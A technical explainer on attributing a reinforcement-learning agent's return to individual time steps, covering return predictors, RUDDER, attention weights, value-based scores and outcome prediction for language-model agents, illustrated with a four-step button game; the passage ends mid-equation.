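# Self-explaining reinforcement-learning agents and models that predict an episode's return

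## What it means to explain an agent's return

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn it reward. Such agents play video games and steer robots. Once training ends, the weights of a neural network usually determine the agent's behaviour, and even a full recording of a win or a loss often doesn't show which moments decided the result. Explaining the agent's return means identifying those moments and saying in what sense they mattered, since a moment can predict the result perfectly without influencing it.

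### The basic terms

At each time step the agent observes a *state*, a description of its surroundings such as a screen image or a set of joint angles, and picks an *action*. The environment then produces a numerical *reward* and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, which gives each action a probability in each state. An *episode*, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one complete run. The *return* is the total reward of the episode. In many games the only reward comes at the end, so the return equals this *final reward*. The *target agent* is the trained agent whose behaviour someone wants to explain.

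Many algorithms also discount. They multiply a reward that lies *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that near rewards weigh more than distant ones. From step *t* of an episode with *T* steps, the discounted return is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T .$$

With γ = 1 and *t* = 1 this is the plain total.

The remaining terms are averages over the ways an episode could continue. The value function *V*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* onward if the agent follows its policy. The action-value function *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), measures how much better or worse that action is than the policy's average in the same state.

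### A four-step game

A small game illustrates these quantities. It has four steps and two buttons, green and red. Only the press at step 3 counts, and green is correct. At step 4 a lamp is lit if that press was correct and dark otherwise. The reward comes at the end and is 1 if the press was correct and 0 otherwise. At every step the agent presses green with probability 0.9, independently of its other presses. There is no discounting.

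| Step | What the agent observes | Effect of the press | *V* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step number | none | 0.9 | 0.9 for either button |
| 2 | step number | none | 0.9 | 0.9 for either button |
| 3 | step number | decides the reward | 0.9 | 1 for green, 0 for red |
| 4 | step number and lamp | none | 1 if lit, 0 if dark | same as *V* |

At step 3, the advantage of green is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and that of red is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. At every other step, the advantage is zero. Discounting would make *V* slightly harder to interpret. With γ = 0.9, it would rise from 0.66 to 0.73 to 0.81 over the first three steps only because the reward is getting closer.

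*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar toy problem, in which the first action alone determines the outcome, to show that an action can be optimal without deserving credit. Once the agent has made the right first move, every later action is optimal because none can change the result, and for the same reason none contributes to it. The presses at steps 1, 2 and 4 of the button game are likewise optimal only because they can't affect the outcome.

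### Why this action, and which step

Most research on explaining such agents focuses on which features of an observation led the agent to choose a particular action, typically shown as a heat map over a game screen. Which steps of an episode decided the result is a separate question, a distinction Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) made explicit in *EDGE*, which introduced a return predictor with readable weights. In the button game, a researcher could find that the network reacts to the step number when it presses green without learning whether step 3 matters. Even a researcher who knew that step 3 alone decides the result would still need to explain why the agent gets it wrong one time in ten.

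More papers explain single actions than sequences of behaviour. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024, and finds 54 that rank the features behind an action. Thirteen explain a sequence of behaviour, and four of those identify the important elements within it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes a finer distinction between behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (the return it can expect) and predictions (someone's estimate of that return). Its example is a vehicle that follows road signs. The first sign reads "right, 10 miles", but turning left there would also lead to the goal by an equally long route. The second reads "left, 2 miles", and a wrong turn there takes the vehicle off the map. Each turn gives a reward of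 −1, and reaching the goal gives +10.

Beechey and colleagues then divide credit between the two features of each sign, its direction and its distance. They use Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could become known. Direction and distance come out equal in every case, so one number serves for both:

| Sign | Expected return | Credit for the turn taken | Credit for the expected return | Credit for the predicted return |
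|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, 10 miles | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| left, 2 miles | 9 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The first sign affects which way the vehicle turns but not how well it performs. It still lowers a forecast of the return from an average of 8.5 to 8, because an observer who reads the sign learns that the goal is far away. At the second junction, a vehicle without the sign would turn at random and its expected return would be only 4, so the two features share a gain of 5. An explanation that does not state its target could report any of these columns. The follow-up paper *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps this division and trains a separate model for each target.

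These scores are for features of a single state. The scores of interest here are for whole time steps, but they are ambiguous in the same way.

### What "important" can mean

*Time-step importance* is a score for how much one step of an episode matters to its return, and a *critical step* is one with a high score. "Matters" may mean that the step predicts the return, that it causes the return, or that the choice of action at that step makes a difference. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "temporal importance" for the effect of past states and actions on the agent's current action, which does not directly involve the return.

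Take prediction first. The lamp at step 4 is a flawless predictor: when it is lit the return is 1, and when it is dark the return is 0. It also causes nothing. Cut the wire, and a green press at step 3 earns the same reward as before. Recorded episodes cannot expose the difference. Write *p* = 1 for a correct press at step 3 and *l* = 1 for a lit lamp, with 0 otherwise. In every episode *p*, *l* and the return are the same number, so the predictor

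$$\hat{y} = w\,p + (1-w)\,l$$

makes no errors whatever the value of *w*. With *w* = 1 all the weight falls on the press, and with *w* = 0 it all falls on the lamp. A million more episodes would not settle the matter, because *p* and *l* never differ. A predictor that sees states without actions is worse placed still. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) describes a predictor of this kind, and in the button game it would have only the lamp to go on, since the first three states look the same in every episode.

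The problem also occurs outside toy games. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) is about programs that learn by copying an expert. Its best-known example is a driving model whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which gives it a low training error but makes it useless for driving. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes this case and a study closer to return prediction, in which researchers trained reward models on people's comparisons between robot trajectories. The same confusion appeared in three tasks, and large numbers of comparisons did not prevent it.

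Saying that a step *caused* the return makes a claim about an episode that did not happen, in which the agent acted differently. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) make this precise by taking a recorded episode, replacing one or more of its actions, keeping everything the replacement does not affect, and comparing the new return with the old one. They require that an action receive nonzero credit if and only if it is a cause of the return.

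How much credit an action gets depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces the action in the comparison. Suppose the agent pressed green at step 3 and won. If the replacement press is drawn from the agent's own policy, the agent still wins nine times in ten, so the original press gets a credit of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If a coin flip picks the replacement, the agent wins half the time, and the credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For a lost episode, the credits are −0.9 and −0.5. Steps 1, 2 and 4 get zero credit either way. A causal score is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline, though here the baseline affects only the size of the score and not which step gets it.

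The third sense concerns the decision before the agent makes it. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, call a state critical to the extent that the choice of action there influences the expected return. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) defines a state's importance as how much the variance of the return drops once the agent has chosen an action, and weighs all actions equally, regardless of how often the agent takes them. By both definitions, step 3 is the only critical step of the button game.

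This sense differs from the causal one, although the two agree in the button game. Li and colleagues built a game in which they differ. The first action leads either to a "skill" branch, where the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, or to a "luck" branch, where a fair coin does. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on either branch, so the advantage of the first action is zero both ways. But the advantage averages over possible futures, and in a particular episode won by skill, the agent had to reach the branch where its last action could affect the reward. Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they tested, only theirs gives the first action more credit in the skill episode than in the luck episode. The advantage is also zero for the last action on the luck branch, which is correct because that action doesn't affect the reward. Li and colleagues invented the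 method that did best and designed the game to show this difference, but the arithmetic behind the first action's zero advantage is easy to check.

Pignatelli and colleagues class *Q*-values as a measure of statistical correlation, which is easier to learn than causal influence but less robust when the environment changes. That is too harsh for the button game, because the state at step 3 includes everything that affects both the press and the reward. The difference between *Q* = 1 and *Q* = 0 is therefore exactly the effect of pressing one button instead of the other.

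Prediction can also miss a step that matters, which is the opposite of the lamp error. If the agent improves until it presses green every time, every episode returns 1. A return predictor can then be accurate without giving weight to any step, even though step 3 still decides the return. Beechey and colleagues show the same effect in noughts and crosses between two perfect players. Every game ends in a draw, so no square helps to predict the return, even in a position where the agent must block at once or lose. Their outcome scores, by contrast, are highest for the opponent's two marks that make the block necessary.

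Recordings alone are thus a weak basis for causal claims. A more direct check is to change the agent's actions at the high-scoring steps and observe the return. The scores' *fidelity* is how well they match the result. Mask networks use a similar intervention to produce the scores, by learning which steps can be hidden or randomised without changing the return.

### Which object is readable

Papers in this area often call a method "interpretable" or "self-explaining" without making clear whether people can read the policy, a model of the policy's results, or a commentary on such a model.

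A *self-explaining policy* is the agent's own decision rule in readable form, such as a short decision tree that selects the actions. A *surrogate* is a separate model fitted to the agent's recorded behaviour or results and explained in the agent's place. Some surrogates copy the agent's choice of actions, while a *return predictor* takes a whole or partial episode and predicts the episode's return. If the surrogate's own parameters or outputs serve as the explanation, it is a *self-explainable model*. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from applying a second method to an opaque return predictor, such as a large recurrent network, to work out which steps it relied on. Saulières lists 54 works whose policy is readable by its form and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque policy, half of them decision trees.

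A surrogate can be fully readable while the policy stays opaque. In the button game, the rule "The return is 1 if the lamp is lit, otherwise 0" is readable by anyone and always predicts the return correctly, but it reveals nothing about the network that presses the buttons. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) make this point about readable copies of a policy in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier review with the same title as Saulières's. They write that what the user gets "is still the approximated model, not the original policy". They add that a copy learns only from situations the agent met during recording, and may fail in new ones.

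Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. Her argument concerns the model that makes the decision, which here is the policy. A self-explainable return predictor meets her standard for the predictor itself, but it does not make the policy interpretable.

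Post-hoc explanation can go wrong in two ways. The predictor may misrepresent what decided the agent's results, and the explanation may misrepresent the predictor. Guo and colleagues object to post-hoc explanation for the second reason, since many such techniques approximate the network with something simpler. A self-explainable surrogate avoids the second error but can still make the first. A self-explaining policy avoids both, but someone has to train it in that form or replace the old agent with it, which sometimes reduces performance.

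A readable policy also doesn't show which step decided the result. The agent in the button game follows a one-line rule: press green with probability 0.9 at every step. The rule describes the agent's behavior completely, but it doesn't show that only step 3 counts, because the game determines which steps count.

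## Choosing a method, preparing the episodes and fitting a first return predictor

Someone who wants to know which steps decided an agent's results is usually limited to the methods their access allows. A customer who buys a trained robot controller may receive only logs, while the team that trained it has the simulator and the networks and can retrain the agent from scratch.

| What the analyst has | Method this allows | Where the explanation comes from |
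|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes only | Return predictor | The steps on which a model relies to predict the return |
| A simulator and the right to query the policy | Mask network | The steps at which random actions change the return |
| The agent's *V* or *Q* | Value-based scores | The agent's own estimates of what each action is worth |
| Freedom to retrain the agent | Self-explaining policy | The new policy's own parameters or outputs |

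More access adds options without removing any, so the team that trained the agent can also fit a return predictor to its logs.

Guo and colleagues assume the least access. Their method uses states, actions and rewards but not the policy network or a value function, so it works whatever the agent's internal structure. Checking the scores it gives to steps, however, requires a simulator and a policy to query, because they replay a recorded episode up to its highest-scoring steps, force random actions there and let the agent finish the game.

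### Preparing the episodes

According to the supplement to EDGE, Guo and colleagues took trained agents for five games and ran each one many times with different random seeds. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the target agent was a simulated runner trying to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend it was a kicker facing a defender. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Pendulum it swings a pendulum upright.

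| Game | State | Action | Steps | Training episodes | Test episodes | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 80 × 80 image | 1 of 6 | 200 | 21,500 | 1,880 | win or loss |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 380 numbers | 17 numbers | 200 | 31,900 | 2,000 | win or loss |
| Kick-And-Defend | 380 numbers | 17 numbers | 200 | 31,500 | 2,000 | win or loss |
| CartPole | 4 numbers | 1 of 2 | 200 | 29,500 | 4,200 | regression |
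| Pendulum | 3 numbers | 1 number | 100 | 28,000 | 4,000 | regression |

Each episode supplies only one label. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the predictor is trained on about 6.4 million steps but must learn which steps matter from 31,900 episode results.

**What to record.** The predictor needs the state and action at every step, plus the return as its target. The rewards should not be inputs, because the predictor could then add them up and ignore everything else. Anyone who plans to test the scores later should also save the random seeds, so that a replay can restore the environment to the same state. When the agent is a language model, the episode is text, and someone has to choose which parts to keep. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) keeps the agent's actions and the environment's replies, but leaves out the agent's internal reasoning because it added no useful signal to the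 other two.

Guo and colleagues use the final reward as the prediction target when it is the only reward, and the summed reward otherwise. Win-or-loss games suit classification, where the model outputs the probability of a win, and continuous returns suit regression. Regression can also estimate the probability of a win. If wins count as 1 and losses as 0, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean return, which equals that probability.

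**Padding.** Networks process episodes in batches of equal length, so Guo and colleagues pad all episodes of a game to the same number of steps. This padding can reveal the return. In CartPole, the agent gets one point for every step that the pole stays up, so the return equals the episode's length, and a predictor could get it exactly right by counting the padding, without learning which movements kept the pole up. The position of the padding also matters. If it goes at the end, the last rally might finish at step 90 in a short Pong episode and at step 200 in a long one, and a model with one fixed weight per position would give the two rallies unrelated weights.

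**Steps that give away the answer.** Some real tasks include a step that reveals the outcome, like the lamp in the button game. AgentClinic is a set of simulated medical cases in which a language-model agent questions a patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. The agent is graded on the diagnosis in its closing message, so Gill and colleagues remove that message before grouping the steps into recurring situations. They also keep only cases in which the agent does worse without its tools. In the others, the agent could often reach the diagnosis from memory, and a predictor could then tell successes from failures without reading how the agent got there. Removing step 4 from the button game would similarly leave the press at step 3 as the only clue.

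**Wins and losses.** A strong agent mostly wins, so its recordings contain few losses. This may explain why one of the predictors that Guo and colleagues trained on Pong failed. The predictor, a recurrent network, reached an accuracy of 88.9%, but they found that it leaned entirely towards wins and could not recognise losses. A rule that calls every episode a win has an accuracy equal to the agent's win rate. If the network did this, about 1,671 of the 1,880 test episodes were wins. A network with attention reached 99.9% on the same game, so the recordings were good enough to train an accurate predictor.

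A predictor like this is useless for explanation, even if it is accurate, because its output hardly changes between episodes and so leaves no differences for individual steps to explain. Guo and colleagues suspect that this bias is why six saliency methods performed alike on Pong. The same methods got the best possible result, 0, in a stability test that adds small random changes to an episode and measures how far the importance scores move, but a predictor that ignored its input could also produce that result.

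The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy on wins and losses separately. Another is to report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. A constant predictor has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the share of wins. Gill and colleagues use the AUROC and also address imbalance before evaluation. They run each task ten times, discard tasks on which every run succeeds or every run fails, and record 50 runs per model on the rest. During training they draw equal numbers of successes and failures.

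Rebalancing has a side effect that matters for step scores, because it changes what the predictions mean. If *q* is the prediction of a model trained on equal numbers of wins and losses, and π is the true share of wins, the corrected probability *p* satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With π = 0.9, a prediction of 0.5 goes back to 0.9.

### Gradients of a recurrent network

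The simplest return predictor is a recurrent neural network. It processes the episode one step at a time and updates a short list of numbers, its memory, with each new state and action. After the last step, a final layer turns the memory into a predicted return. The memory can be very small. Guo and colleagues list recurrent layers of 4 numbers for Pong and 8 for You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend, preceded by layers that compress each state and action.

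Such a network doesn't produce step scores, so a post-hoc method has to compute them. Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a step's input. If *F* is the network and *x*ₜ holds the state and action at step *t*, the score is the size of the derivative, ‖∂*F*/∂*x*ₜ‖.

This works badly where the predictor is confident. Suppose that in the button game

$$F = \sigma\big(20\,(p - 0.5)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

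where *p* is 1 for a green press at step 3 and 0 for a red one. After a green press the prediction is 0.99995, and the slope at that point is about 0.0009. Moving *p* from 1 to 0.99 hardly affects so confident a prediction, although moving it all the way to 0 would reverse it. In this idealised network the other steps still score lower, at exactly zero. In a trained network with thousands of small irregularities, a slope of 0.0009 would easily get lost. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, reject gradients for this reason among others: a gradient captures the effect of slightly disturbing an action, which can be tiny even when the action contributed a great deal.

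Integrated gradients address the problem by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline episode *x*′ to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). If the baseline is a red press, a green press at step 3 gets a score of almost exactly 1. But in a lost episode the agent also pressed red, so its press equals the baseline, the difference in front of the integral is zero, and the press gets a score of zero. Guo and colleagues tried a variant with a uniform baseline, among other methods. With baselines drawn at random, the red press would get a negative score on average. Any path from a baseline to the input also passes through inputs that no game produces and that the predictor was not trained on, such as a press halfway between green and red or a blend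 of two screens.

Recurrent networks add another difficulty because the gradient for an early step passes back through every later update of the memory and usually shrinks on the way, so early steps can score low merely because they are early. Guo and colleagues therefore had good reason to use a recurrent design that gives the memory more direct access to past inputs. They applied six gradient methods to it and found that integrated gradients explained the network best overall. To measure this, they checked whether the network still predicted the right result from the highest-scoring steps alone, which tests the explanation against the predictor rather than the game.

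### RUDDER: the change in the prediction

RUDDER gets its scores from the predictions themselves. A recurrent network of a type called LSTM, which can learn what to store and for how long, predicts the final return after every step instead of only at the end. Write *g*ₜ for the prediction after step *t* and *g*₀ for the average return before anything has happened. The credit for step *t* is the change in the prediction:

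$$c_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

When the credits are added up, every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = (g_1 - g_0) + (g_2 - g_1) + \dots + (g_T - g_{T-1}) = g_T - g_0 .$$

If the last prediction is correct, the credits account exactly for the gap between this episode's return and the average one.

In the button game the agent wins nine times in ten, so a perfect predictor starts at 0.9. The presses at steps 1 and 2 have no effect, so the prediction stays at 0.9. At step 3, a correct press makes the win certain and raises the prediction to 1, while a wrong press makes the loss certain and lowers it to 0. The lamp then adds no new information, so the prediction doesn't change.

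| Episode | *g*₀ | *g*₁ | *g*₂ | *g*₃ | *g*₄ | Credit for step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct press | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Wrong press | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

The two numbers differ in size because the prediction made before the press already reflects that a correct press is much more likely than a wrong one. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat win-or-loss games as a special case in which the credit is the change in the probability of success.

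The credits in a won episode of this game can never sum to more than 0.1. A strong agent's wins therefore have to be explained by small differences, and spurious changes of 0.05 in the prediction can hide them. Lost episodes are much easier to explain. A predictor trained on rebalanced episodes without the correction above would start at 0.5 and credit step 3 with +0.5 or −0.5.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the first step the whole first prediction, *g*₁, because they wanted to distribute the full reward. In the button game, this would make the irrelevant first press look like the most important step of every win. When the aim is explanation, the first step should instead receive *g*₁ − *g*₀.

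**Luck.** The credit for a step covers more than the agent's action. With no reward before the end and no discounting, a perfect predictor outputs *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) after step *t*, and the change splits into two parts:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = A(s_t,a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big].$$

The first part is the advantage of the action. The bracket measures how much chance events in the environment have changed the expected return since the agent's last move. Suppose the machine jams half the time between steps 2 and 3, the agent can see the jam, and a jam always means a loss. The prediction after step 2 is now 0.45. In a jammed game it drops to 0 at step 3, which gives that step a credit of −0.45 even though neither button could have helped. RUDDER correctly locates the loss around that step, but an engineer would be wrong to blame it on the agent's button press.

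**Explaining away.** A predictor trained only on complete episodes may rely on the lamp instead of the press. Its prediction would then stay at 0.9 until step 4, and the lamp would get all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use "explaining away" to describe a model that relies on late states that summarise what happened and misses the earlier actions that caused it. They train the network to predict at every step, which is enough in the button game. The error after step 3 is smallest if the network uses the press, and once it does, the lamp gets no credit. They also feed the network differences between consecutive steps, so that a state can't simply store the history. In their Atari experiments, the network received the pixel-by-pixel difference between two frames, together with the current frame. Differences alone would not solve the problem in the button game, because the lamp's change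 from dark to lit reveals the result just as clearly.

They chose an LSTM for a related reason. A network without memory estimates the expected return from scratch at each step, and each new error looks like a contribution. An LSTM carries most of its memory from one step to the next, so the errors in neighbouring predictions tend to be similar and largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. They acknowledge that very long sequences are still a problem and that spurious credits can still occur.

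Arjona-Medina and colleagues built RUDDER to speed up training by giving the agent the redistributed credits instead of the delayed reward. Of 52 Atari games, it learned faster than the standard method on 32 and ended with higher scores on 29. The improvement was largest in games with long delays. In *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum*, Wang, Ye and Liu (2019) point out that redistributing the reward doesn't guarantee a faster or better result. Their own method learns a weight for each reward in the episode, so it can't help rank steps when the only reward comes at the end.

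Faster training would be weak evidence that the step scores are correct. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward, well or badly, leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as each episode's total stays the same. An agent can therefore learn to play well even when the credit is on the wrong steps. The paper shows one Bowling episode in which the credit falls on the moves that steer the ball, which is encouraging but only a single example.

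Later methods drop the running prediction. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) summarises several of them. The most direct fits a small reward *r̂* to every state and action so that the rewards sum to the return:

$$\min_{\hat r}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This brings the lamp problem back, since the fit is perfect whether *r̂* rewards the press or the lamp. It also leaves constants undetermined, because adding 1 to every reward at step 1 and subtracting 1 from every reward at step 2 changes no total. Another method shares each return equally among the steps. Every step of a won button game then gets 0.25, so a single game explains nothing, but averages over many games do separate the presses. Green at step 3 averages 0.25 and red 0, while at steps 1 and 2 both buttons average 0.225.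 The averages don't distinguish the lamp from the press, however. A compromise between the two methods fits the return from random subsets of steps, which reduces the computation needed for long episodes but loses some accuracy.

### Weights in front of the predictor

Attention and rationale networks build the scores into the predictor. Both have the form

$$\hat y = g\big(\theta(x)\odot x\big),$$

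where θ(*x*) is a set of weights, one per step, the symbol ⊙ multiplies each step by its weight, and *g* is the network that makes the prediction. In an attention network the weights are usually positive and sum to 1. In a rationale network they act as a selection, so that *g* sees a few chosen steps and nothing else. The analyst reads θ(*x*) as the importance of the steps.

Guo and colleagues object that θ(*x*) need not reflect what *g* has learned. In the button game, for example, let *x*ₜ be 1 for green and 0 for red, let the weights be 0.7 for step 1 and 0.1 for each of the others, and let *g* multiply the third weighted input by 10 and discard the rest. The prediction is then 10 × 0.1 × *x*₃ = *x*₃, which is always correct. Step 1 has seven times the weight of step 3, but the predictor doesn't use step 1 at all. Training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards only accurate predictions.

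Many attention networks weight the memory of a recurrent network instead of the raw steps, which further weakens the link between a weight and its step. The memory at step 4 includes the press at step 3, so a large weight on step 4 may be due to that press.

A rationale network can still leak the result through the selector's choice of steps, even though *g* never receives the steps left out. The selector's input is the whole episode, including the lamp. It could pass *g* the first press from every won episode and the second press from every lost one, and *g* could learn to infer the result from *which* press it received. The network would then predict perfectly from two presses that have no effect on the game.

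Researchers in language processing had already argued about this. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in text models often had little correlation with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights after training, even though the network had learned them together with its other parameters. One of the tests they proposed replaces the learned weights with equal ones. If the model does as well as before, its attention was not contributing much. They also trained models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights,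 and found that these weights were less useful to a simpler model than the originals.

The reply refutes the claim that attention can never explain anything, but it doesn't establish that a given return predictor's weights are right, and the counterexample above stands. Attention weights are therefore best treated as candidate step scores that need testing. Guo and colleagues found in their own fidelity tests that neither attention nor rationale networks consistently beat post-hoc methods, so they moved the readable weights to the predictor's last layer.

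Attention is still attractive because it takes so little computation, and *AttnSR* (2026) uses it to reward individual steps of a language-model agent during training. The method traces attention back from the agent's final message to earlier steps, reduces its bias toward recent steps, and divides a bonus among the steps according to the result. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 91.2% to 97.1%, while a control that gave later steps larger bonuses reached 92.3%. Each method was trained only once, and the control also differed in the size of its bonuses, so the comparison can't isolate the contribution of attention. The paper describes attention as a heuristic signal of relevance, not evidence of causal contribution.

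The *AttnSR* scores are also limited as an explanation because the result of the episode determines the sign of the bonus. All intermediate steps get positive scores if the episode succeeded and negative scores if it failed, so a blunder that the agent repaired on the way to success would get a positive score. RUDDER can give such a blunder negative credit and the repair positive credit.

### Predicting the results of language-model agents

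Episodes of language-model agents can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that such models process), and much of that text is irrelevant to the result. Gill and colleagues' outcome predictor, Precog-RM, shortens the input by using an existing text encoder to turn each action and each reply into a single vector. A small transformer, a network that relates all parts of a sequence to one another, then combines these vectors into one that represents the whole episode.

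For a new task the predictor needs a few episodes with known results. It averages the vectors of the successes and those of the failures, and compares a new episode with both averages. With distances *d*ₛ to the successes and *d*_f to the failures, the predicted probability of success is

$$\hat p = \frac{e^{-d_s}}{e^{-d_s}+e^{-d_f}}.$$

Gill and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks, with three language models on each. The AUROC on tasks kept out of training ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. With two labelled successes and two labelled failures, the predictor matched the best simpler method given eight of each. It worked fairly well on language models left out of its training, but on a benchmark left out of training it did no better than an untrained version. A new kind of task will therefore probably require training a new predictor.

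A second version predicts from unfinished episodes and abstains when it is unsure. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, it stopped 45% of episodes early at a confidence threshold of 0.9, and 84% of those predictions were right. On AgentClinic its accuracy was close to chance. It seems worth trying to get RUDDER-style credits by subtracting each prediction from the next. But Gill and colleagues assess the model as a forecaster and as a way to save computing time in training. Its most confident predictions were also wrong 16% of the time, which suggests that many of the credits would be noise.

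An analyst who can run the agent doesn't need to fit a predictor to get such a curve. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) scores each partial episode by letting the agent finish it *N* times and averaging the results:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(\tau_t, e^{(i)}\big),$$

where τₜ is the episode up to step *t* and *e*⁽ⁱ⁾ is one sampled completion. This estimates the value of the position directly, so no lamp can distract it. The price is computation. With 100 completions, an estimate near 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03, and an episode of 200 steps needs 20,000 completions, almost as many runs as the whole Pong training set in EDGE.

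Scores for individual steps need a separate test, and two papers from 2026 test them differently. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) compares step scores with annotations of 184 failed episodes, each labelled with its earliest critical error. A method counts as correct on an episode only if its lowest-scoring step is exactly the labelled one. This test is demanding but slightly skewed. If a first mistake cuts the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6 and a second cuts it from 0.6 to 0, the label marks the first mistake, but perfectly accurate RUDDER credit would be lowest at the second. Because the test uses only failed episodes, it also can't show whether a method can identify the steps that lead to success.

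*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) uses intervention instead. It measures the effect of steering the agent at each step of every episode, and records how uncertain the language model was at the same steps. Intervening at every step takes a lot of work, but a test limited to high-scoring steps can find only false alarms, not critical steps that the method scored low.

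## Scoring steps from the agent's own value estimates

Many training algorithms need an estimate of *V* or *Q*, so a trained agent often comes with one. Anyone with access to this estimate can use it to score the steps of an episode without fitting a return predictor, and often without a simulator. There are several ways to compute such scores, and they give different results even on the four-step game.

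The simplest takes *V*(*s*) itself and treats the state with the highest value as the most important. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use the gap between the best and the worst action instead:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average over all |𝒜| actions. They call a state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold *t*:

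$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t .$$

Other scores use only the policy's action probabilities, on the assumption that an agent has strong preferences where its choice matters. One is the probability of the most likely action minus that of the least likely. Huang and colleagues also use the entropy of the policy, −∑ π(*a*|*s*) log π(*a*|*s*), which is low when the agent nearly always picks the same action, and treat low-entropy states as critical.

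In the four-step game, the agent presses green with probability 0.9 at every step, but only the press at step 3 counts:

| Score | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 after a win | Step 4 after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Best *Q* minus worst *Q* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best *Q* minus average *Q* | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Most minus least probable action | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
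| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both *Q* scores select step 3. In a won game, *V* is highest at step 4, where the press does nothing, and in a lost game, the first three steps tie for the highest *V*. The last two scores are useless here because the agent prefers green just as strongly when the buttons have no effect.

The two *Q* scores can rank steps differently when one action is disastrous. Suppose a third button forfeits the game at any step, and the agent never presses it. The gap between best and worst is now 0.9 at steps 1 and 2, and 1 at both step 3 and step 4 after a win, so it no longer singles out step 3. Best minus average still does, at 0.3 for steps 1 and 2, 0.67 for step 3, and 0.33 for step 4 after a win. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness of their best-minus-worst score, noting that with many actions available, the worst may be one the agent would never consider.

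### A high value is not a contribution

*V*(*s*) measures how good the situation is, including the effects of earlier steps. In the button game, *V* reaches 1 at step 4 because of the press at step 3.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how the two quantities fit together. Without discounting, the return of any episode is

$$G = V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[A(s_t,a_t) + B_t\big],$$

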